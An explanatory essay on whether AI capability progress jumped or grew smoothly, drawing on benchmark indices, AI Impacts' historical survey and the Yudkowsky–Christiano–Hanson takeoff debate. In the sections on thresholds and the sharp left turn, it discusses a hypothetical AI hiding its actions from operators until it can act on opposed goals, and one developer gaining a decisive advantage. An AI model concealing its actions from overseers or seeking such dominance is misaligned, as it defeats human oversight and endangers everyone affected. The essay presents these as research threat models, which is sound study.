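# Did AI progress jump? The 2023–2025 benchmark record and the debate over continuous and discontinuous takeoff

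## What the dispute is about and how benchmarks can test it

In AI risk research, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued for almost two decades about how that period will begin. Some expect a continuous takeoff, in which AI approaches human level along predictable trends and each new best system is modestly better than the last. Others expect a discontinuous takeoff, in which a system far stronger than its predecessors arrives with little warning in the earlier record. Before 2023, researchers argued mostly from analogies, such as human evolution and nuclear weapons. Language models released since then have been tested often enough that researchers can now use benchmark scores to test part of the disagreement.

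In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a danger to humanity, argued for a sudden break in AI progress. He thought an AI rewriting its own algorithms should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate enormously, because orderly growth would need a finely balanced law of diminishing returns, which he considered very unlikely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who defines slow takeoff by economic growth, holds that the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* compares these statements and finds more agreement than the rhetoric suggests. Both camps think progress will be extremely fast once AI matches people at everything, including AI research, but they disagree about the period before that.

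The answer matters for safety work because continuous progress would give researchers weaker versions of the dangerous systems first, in which they could find faults and try out remedies. After a large jump, a remedy that worked on weaker systems might have to work at the first attempt on a very different one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, adds two political consequences. A discontinuity makes it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that a single deployment determines much of what follows. Both outcomes arguably require a large jump. Continuous progress doesn't guarantee safety, though. In Christiano's view, it means serious problems appear earlier, before anyone has built the most powerful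 systems.

### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People who call AI progress discontinuous may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

A "jump" may mean a step in level, where one new system scores well above the earlier trend. Progress may then return to its old pace.

They may mean a change in slope, in which the yearly gain becomes larger and stays larger, though no single system looks surprising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also counts a sudden change of rate as a discontinuity, and reads the takeoff scenario in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as having two such changes, neither of which requires a jump in ability. AI Impacts measures only steps in level. Using "discontinuity" only for those steps and "slope change" for a lasting change of rate avoids much confusion.

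Or they may mean a jump relative to inputs such as computing power ("compute") and research effort. A company that spends ten times as much as anyone before it may well produce a model far above the trend, even though each unit of compute improves the model no more than usual. The reverse can also happen, when a new method arrives as budgets fall and scores stay on trend. The notes titled *Discontinuous Progress* quote a call from AI Impacts for research on this distinction, specifically on how far programs that play the board game Go jumped in playing strength after adjusting for hardware. Input-adjusted jumps are more worrying for anyone concerned about a small team overtaking the world, because outsiders can often see a giant data centre coming but can rarely foresee a new idea.

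Speed is a separate matter again. Take two invented abilities, each measured once a year on a scale with no upper limit.

| Year | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 160 | 18 |
| 6 | 320 | 42 |

In both columns, the gain in the last year is larger than all the earlier gains combined. Anyone who noticed by year 3 that column A was doubling could have predicted every later score exactly, but the first five entries in column B gave no way to predict the 42. Ability A therefore grows fast and continuously, while ability B has a discontinuity even though it grows slowly and ends far lower.

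### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it. In a formula:

discontinuity in years = (new score − score the trend implied for that date) ÷ earlier yearly rate

Ability B had been rising by 2 a year, so the trend implied 20 for year 6. It reached 42, a jump of (42 − 20) ÷ 2, or 11 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a longer gap between measurements. A metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The trend implied 610, so the discontinuity is (800 − 610) ÷ 2, or 95 years. Because the formula compares the new score with the score the trend implied for that date, a long stall followed by an exact return to the trend counts as a discontinuity of zero.

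AI Impacts reports jumps equal to ten or more years of earlier progress and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It put a 2007 advance in computer chess at a little over five years. Discover magazine reported AI Impacts' estimate that nuclear weapons equalled about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives.

Choosing the trend is harder than doing the arithmetic. For ability A the right trend is exponential, so applying the formula to the number of doublings gives a jump of zero in year 6. A straight line from year 1 to year 5 would instead give a rate of 37.5 a year, an implied score of 197.5, and a spurious discontinuity of more than three years. As rules of thumb, AI Impacts uses straight lines unless the data curve upwards, leans towards exponentials in doubtful cases, and accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. A change in slope can therefore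 register as one or two discontinuities before the group updates the baseline. It also reserves the label "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, because a point that misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data is not surprising.

### Benchmarks and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as physics questions or software bugs to repair, with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same tasks to many models and compare their scores. A human baseline is the score people get on those tasks. It depends heavily on who took the test, how long they had and what they could look up, so "above human level" means little without those details.

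The frontier at any date is the best score that any released model has reached by then, so it never falls. Unreleased models do not count, so if a company improves its models gradually in private and then releases one, the progress can look like a sudden jump from outside.

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that further improvement no longer shows. Most benchmarks saturate within months or years of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. For example, the later models o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. A benchmark can also be too hard to show improvement. GPT-2 was a much better model than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics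 problems. A single benchmark therefore shows progress only while models score in its middle range, and those scores can rise abruptly even when the underlying progress is gradual.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability estimated from many benchmarks together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares tests with each of them. With enough such links, researchers can estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Ho and colleagues' published version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

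The link between ability and score is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs and flattens out again. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%. The slope governs how quickly the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a test built from visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, which consists of machine-learning tasks on unusual data, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same climb takes about 35 points.

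Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best ARC-AGI score would go from 20% to 80% in eleven months, while the best WeirdML score would take two and a half years to rise as far. A reader who saw only the ARC-AGI chart might well report a sudden leap in machine reasoning, even though the ECI had risen steadily.

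The equation does not determine the scale. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale and flattening the slopes to match, gives the same predictions. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The units are therefore arbitrary, but a jump measured in years does not depend on them, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancel. It is harder to say what a point represents. The fit does not use release dates or compute, so if ECI scores form a straight line over time, that line is not built into the method.

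The index has weaknesses that matter for finding jumps. It compresses ability into one number, though Ho and colleagues say that ability is not really one-dimensional. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A jump in only one skill could therefore be hidden by the average. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which inflates the results. The index also becomes less precise as tests saturate. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model built on Epoch's data to find that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would fix a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would fix it only to within 4.

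In November 2026 Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, changed how Epoch AI computes the index. The older method found the single set of values that best fitted the scores. The Bayesian method estimates a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI now publishes the average with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, if the statistical model is right. The new method also allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The Bayesian method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive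 to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on that choice.

ECI also shows that AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is poorly suited to this field. Epoch AI estimates that models without the newer reasoning training improve by 6 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would be a single jump of 60 points. The whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 126) to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (174) is 48 points. In a record this short, a jump worth one or two years of progress is already important, and a ten-year threshold would miss it.

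### Time horizon, reasoning models and the weight of evidence

It is hard to tell from percentages or ECI points what a model can do in practice. The evaluation group METR therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores correlate closely with the logarithm of the time horizon (r² = 0.85). Epoch AI estimated that, when ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

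A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. If the benchmark record contains a step or a change of slope, it most likely appears with their release.

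A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a smooth record through 2025 had a 90% chance under continuous takeoff and a 60% chance under a theory that predicts a jump only near human level, the ratio would be 1.5. The textbook chapter *Bayesian framework* reproduces guidelines by the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, who rate anything between 1 and 3 as worth no more than a bare mention. If the rival theory instead predicted jumps throughout AI's progress and gave the smooth record only a 10% chance, the ratio would be 9, which they call positive evidence. The same record can therefore count heavily against one version of the sudden-gains view and hardly at all against another, depending on what its holders expected to see before AI reached human level.

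## The case for continuous progress

The usual starting point for the continuous view is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano. Its central argument has two premises. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) would affect the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both are true, somebody will build the worse version first, and the world will already have changed a great deal by the time AGI arrives.

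The case is largely economic. Christiano argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone with half that sum could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by training an AI that could merely transform the economy. He therefore expects jumps mainly in fields where few people have been trying to make progress. He attributes the sudden progress in computer Go to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it becomes dangerous, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

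Christiano answers most proposed causes of a jump by arguing that a weaker version will come first. For instance, someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. He thinks the contrast between humans and chimpanzees is the best argument for a jump, though still a weak one, and he counts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to continuous progress in the history of technology.

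Few people dispute that worse versions are easier to build. The second premise is easier to challenge, because some things are useless until they are good enough. For example, an aircraft with 95% of the range needed to cross the Atlantic can't carry passengers across it.

### The economic test

Christiano proposed a test of his view based on world output. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now takes around fifteen years to double.

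On this definition, a slow takeoff brings larger effects sooner. Weak AI would transform the economy before anyone built the strongest systems, so people would be making decisions about AI safety during an upheaval. In a fast takeoff, the world might look much as it did in 2018 until one developer was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that "sooner" means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they don't necessarily expect large effects at an earlier date.

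Economic output is also an awkward measure of AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total growth, and then dominate the economy almost at once. A reply published with the essay uses a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. In this model, the takeoff counts as slow if AI output grows by less than a factor of roughly three each year.

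Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples each year. When AI output equals human output, the total is about 2.2 times what it was four years earlier and the first one-year doubling is just beginning, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. The economy has grown by only roughly a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

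The same reply lists reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this model implies, mainly that people and AI produce more together than they would working separately. Another commenter thinks this effect is negligible. Whoever is right, the economy could fail Christiano's test without any jump in ability, so we can't tell from a smooth benchmark record whether takeoff will be slow in his sense.

### Hanson's argument from many small innovations

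The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against sudden takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in this dispute. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. His argument about innovation doesn't depend on that forecast.

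In the collected text of their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss UberTool, an imaginary company whose costs have fallen so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answers that it would need an invention on the scale of animal brains. Hanson thinks that stories of sudden AI takeover require something like UberTool. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson describes the scenario he doubts, where a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its AI then quickly pull ahead of everyone else.

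Hanson is doubtful because he thinks innovations are usually small and useful only within a limited field. In a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he cited Google, whose software advances gave it a large advantage within its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He thinks intelligence is probably divided similarly, so an insight in one area would not let an AI win in all the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said that ins
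ects' intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

Hanson restated the case in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He writes that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. An advance with all three properties should be rarer still. The full takeover scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, and he puts its chance at much less than 1%.

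That reasoning is weaker if the three properties tend to occur together. An advance in general reasoning, for example, might be both large and broad for the same reason. Language models have also weakened Hanson's claim about narrow scope, since one model can now write software, translate and solve mathematics problems. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, was a single idea that proved useful in many fields. But Google researchers published it in 2017 and competitors adopted it, which fits Hanson's view that broad technologies rarely remain secret.

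Hanson thinks change could be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and output might then double every few months or faster. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly over whether one project could cause such a change by itself. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he doubts that being better has a "lumpy conceptual essence" and observes that current machine learning systems are fairly close to each other in ability.

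### How often technologies have jumped

Hanson and Christiano both rely on the historical claim that large jumps are rare. AI Impacts set out to check this claim in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. Discover reported that the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The researchers then chose a measure for each case, collected historical data on it, and counted every jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Contributors worked on the project from at least 2015 to 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019).

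*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of them worth at least a century. Many of these were departures from trends too patchy to support a prediction. Setting those aside leaves 14 large jumps in 12 trends, caused by ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature.

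AI Impacts found jumps in 12 of 38 trends, but it had gone looking for them, so the share among ordinary technologies should be lower. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The results also varied with what each trend measured.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
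| One physical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Christiano's argument predicts this pattern. A rich enthusiast can choose to build an enormous ship, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel more or less did with the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Sudden leaps are harder to make on something that many people are paid to improve. However, only six trends measured how well a product does its job, so this is weak evidence.

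Several of the ten jumps also had continuous causes. Early aircraft improved gradually in speed and range, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until they had the range to cross. By 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace notes that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump in 1957, when missiles first gained intercontinental range. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the continuous view. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half to about twice the effectiveness of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and they depended on a newly discovered physical process.

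Two of the case studies concern AI. The rating of the best chess program showed no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew wide attention to neural networks in 2012, did not show a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

AI Impacts concludes that the base rate of large jumps is extremely low, but the estimate depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per new data point. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend, which would imply a 2% chance over twenty years. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, and at that rate an AI measure with fifty successive records would have about a 50% chance of at least one. The second calculation probably overstates the chance, because most historical trends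 had few data points, while AI records arrive months apart and leave less room for a jump between them. A larger problem is that the survey counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, so it gives no estimate of how often the smaller jumps that matter in AI's short record occur.

### Whether AI is an ordinary technology

A low base rate is reassuring only if AI resembles the technologies in the survey. In its essay on the likelihood of a discontinuity, AI Impacts considers reasons to think it doesn't. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, whose discovery could bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps were still rare. It would change its mind if there were both strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

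AI Impacts doubts that copying could create a jump in AI progress, even though developers can copy a finished AI onto many computers and the first AGI might soon become millions. All software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread just as easily, but it causes no jump because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore multiplies a jump that has already happened.

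The first AGI might instead excel at something so new that nobody had measured it before. AI Impacts answers that any important new ability would also show up in broader measures with a long history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a good reply to people who expect an obscure ability to make one company rich overnight. It is less convincing against Yudkowsky, who expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effects small until very late. If he is right, profits could stay on trend even if ability jumped. AI Impacts considers the question open and acknowledges that many thinkers disagree with it.

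### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind also uses continuity as a working assumption in its safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. They place no limit on how fast ability can rise over time. They think it plausible that AI will begin to automate research, which could make the inputs grow very quickly. A decade of progress might then take a year without violating the assumption.

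The plan relies on this when it assumes that developers can test and correct their safety methods on each generation of models, and that they only need methods suited to the next few increases in scale.

One reason to expect general ability to improve continuously is that it consists of many separate skills, and jumps in individual skills partly average out. If a model fails all 100 tasks on a test, and its successor has an independent 10% chance of mastering each one, the score will rise by about 10 points, give or take 3. Nobody could predict which tasks would go straight from failure to success, but the total is fairly predictable. If one missing insight were responsible for all 100 failures, the score would stay at zero until somebody found it and then go straight to 100.

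Averages therefore support the continuous view only to the extent that skills improve for separate reasons. The linear rise of the ECI since September 2024 is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with some deep insight remaining undiscovered, so a smooth average is much better evidence about past progress than about the next step.

### Emergent abilities

Individual skills have sometimes appeared suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of large language models, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction across a wide range of sizes, then did much better at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training).

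Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer counts only when every part is correct, steady improvement on the parts can produce a sudden rise in the score. For a ten-digit answer with independent errors, the chance of getting every digit right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

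| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the performance of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them strictly enough. The choice of scoring method explains jumps of this kind well, but this doesn't prove that every sudden gain is an illusion.

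People who use AI, however, often care about the harsh score. A customer has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, or for a program that almost runs. In the table, raising accuracy on single digits from 80% to 95% multiplies the number of fully correct answers by more than five. This matters for Christiano's argument because a slightly worse system may be far less useful on jobs with many steps. Progress could then be continuous in the sense Shah and colleagues assume, while its economic effects arrived abruptly. The smooth measure is still useful, since a forecaster who knew the accuracy on single digits could have predicted the rise in fully correct answers. But someone has to identify the right measure beforehand, and researchers have often found it only after the jump.

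### What would count against continuity

The clearest evidence against this position would be a jump equal to several years of prior progress on a broad measure that many well-funded groups were already trying to improve, without a matching rise in compute or research effort. Fast progress alone would not refute it, nor would a sudden rise on one harshly scored test. AI Impacts says that even one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure people had already been working to improve, would make it expect more of them around AGI.

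Hanson's version would be hard to defend if a small team with ordinary resources found something that put it ahead in many unrelated fields and then kept competitors from copying it. Christiano would be surprised if annual revenue from AI products went from almost nothing to $100 billion without intermediate stages. His economic test could also fail outright, but only after world output had doubled in a single year, which would be far too late to serve as a warning.

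The version that Shah and colleagues adopt is the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer may have trained a surprisingly strong model with far more compute than outsiders knew, and the jump would then be consistent with their assumption. Without published figures for compute and research effort, outsiders can see that a model has beaten the trend but can't tell whether the inputs explain it.

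## The case for sudden gains

Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky thinks one is much more likely. He accepts that many technology trends are smooth, but he thinks every trend comes from an underlying process and stops being a guide when that process changes.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, traces his 2008 dispute with Hanson largely to this point. Hanson forecast from measured growth rates, counting four earlier accelerations (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and expecting the next to follow their pattern. Yudkowsky thought this repeated a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was restraining inflation. When the Fed stopped,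 employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky says the same could happen to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because human engineers produced that trend and there is no reason to expect much faster minds to keep to its timetable.

Hanson objected that anyone can invent a theory about hidden causes, so such theories should first prove useful on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that people who forecast from historical comparisons choose different comparisons and get different results. But he also relies on comparisons, most often between humans and chimpanzees.

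### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, but only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in the design of a mind can greatly change what it can do. Chimpanzees also have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, but the difference in what the two species can do is much smaller.

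Yudkowsky's 2013 paper adds an argument based on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking with a smaller brain, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour the smaller brain because it saves energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to better brains didn't fall off sharply on the way to human level, though he admits that this argument gives almost no numbers.

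Christiano and AI Impacts have a strong reply. Natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, and it hardly mattered whether they could do science, so a simple change might have made them far better at science without selection favouring that change. But AI developers are trying to build useful systems and would look for such a change early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that spends years improving its products before it thinks of opening a sales department. Sales then leap, but only because of an oversight that few companies would make.

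Yudkowsky answered this in a written exchange about *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that natural selection didn't favour humans for their engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people can also design nuclear reactors. There is therefore at least one kind of mind in which a few genetic changes open up many fields at once. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. The human case is good evidence that such designs exist, but it doesn't show that developers will find one suddenly, without first finding weaker versions.

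### When a design is almost complete

Christiano's argument holds only if a slightly worse version of an AI would have nearly as much effect as the AI itself. Yudkowsky thinks this is often false, because some designs work only once every part is good enough. A system can contain 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still be useless. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. None of the Wright brothers' prototypes flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed.

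Some of these thresholds depend on an AI's circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators and another that can hide everything. If both have goals that the operators would oppose, the first has a reason to behave well and wait, while the second can act, even though their test results might differ little.

AI Impacts replies that investment tends to smooth out such thresholds. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay far more for the better gun. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but destruction per dollar may not have.

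This works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, because nobody will overspend to reach a level they don't suspect is important. Value for money is also the wrong measure for a decisive strategic advantage, since an expensive weapon can still win a war.

Incomplete products can earn money, too. In another 2021 conversation, with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky called a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations almost worthless. Companies have since sold driverless taxi rides by limiting the cars to areas they can handle.

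### AlphaGo and the choice of measure

Yudkowsky also distrusts smooth curves that people draw after the event, because researchers can usually find some measure on which an advance looks gradual, even if nobody was following that measure at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone who later chose effective IQ as the measure would see the same rate of progress in both years.

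Yudkowsky's main real-world example of a sudden gain is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it contained little new technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump and tried to measure it during their conversation.

Christiano first measured progress in stones, the handicap unit in Go. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the first published version of AlphaGo was close to that trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power during play explained one of those stones.

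The bigger jump came with the self-taught successor that DeepMind described in 2017. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. Programs had been improving by about 200 points a year, which would have added 1,000 points over those five years. The other 2,200 points are a discontinuity equal to 11 years of progress at the earlier rate. Adjusting for extra hardware and inflated ratings suggested 7 to 9 years, but Christiano's final guess was about 10.

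Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones as the measure of Go strength afterwards because they made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, and that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo. His reply is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but his own estimate of ten years is large enough for AI Impacts to report as a discontinuity.

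Christiano's better defence, which he had already given in *Takeoff Speeds*, is that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind. He distinguishes innovations, which usually start small and have little effect at first, from industries, where many people are already improving something valuable. He thought AI based on large neural networks had become an industry, with fewer big surprises each year. Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive more like an innovation. AlphaGo shows that a rich newcomer can leap ahead in a neglected field, but it is much weaker evidence that one could do so in a field that already has many rich competitors.

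### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the sudden-gains view more specific in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering. He predicts that its alignment, the match between its behaviour and what its developers intended, will not generalise along with its abilities. He calls this the sharp left turn.

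He expects the two to separate because good reasoning works in many fields. Training on very different tasks can therefore push an AI towards the same general competence, but nothing pushes its goals towards the developers' goals with similar force. Soares again uses human evolution as his example. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it did so partly by giving them a desire for sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the desire and invented contraception.

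Soares expects scores on alignment tests to keep rising before the turn and to give developers false confidence. For the same reason, he counts a model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way. He doesn't claim that ability scores must jump before the turn, or that an AI must first improve its own design.

Soares expects sharp bends in established measures once wide generalisation begins, as when humans, using machines, far surpassed other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. But he names no benchmark, level or date. He says that a scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI reaching certain abilities without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify which abilities in advance. He concedes that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

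Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a different explanation of the human leap. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Genes change only once a generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

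On this account, humans advanced suddenly because culture let them keep knowledge that earlier species had been losing. AI developers put most of their computing power into a few large training runs and keep the results, so they don't waste learning on that scale and can't make a similar gain by preserving more of it. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either through AI that contributes to AI research or AI that seeks out its own training data. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human case and thinks developers could study both processes in advance.

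*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. Requiring exactly the same mechanism in both cases would rule out most historical comparisons. Culture also doesn't fully explain human technology, since chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another but haven't built up anything similar.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. He suggested that humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another as AIs might. He acknowledged that copying skills might bring a much smaller gain than crossing that threshold did. Pope's account considerably weakens the inference from humans to AI, but it doesn't rule out a sharp left turn with another cause.

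### Threshold effects and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they accept that METR's time horizon has roughly followed an exponential curve. They argue that a smooth change in a quantity can still have abrupt consequences. They call this a threshold effect and use nuclear fission as their model.

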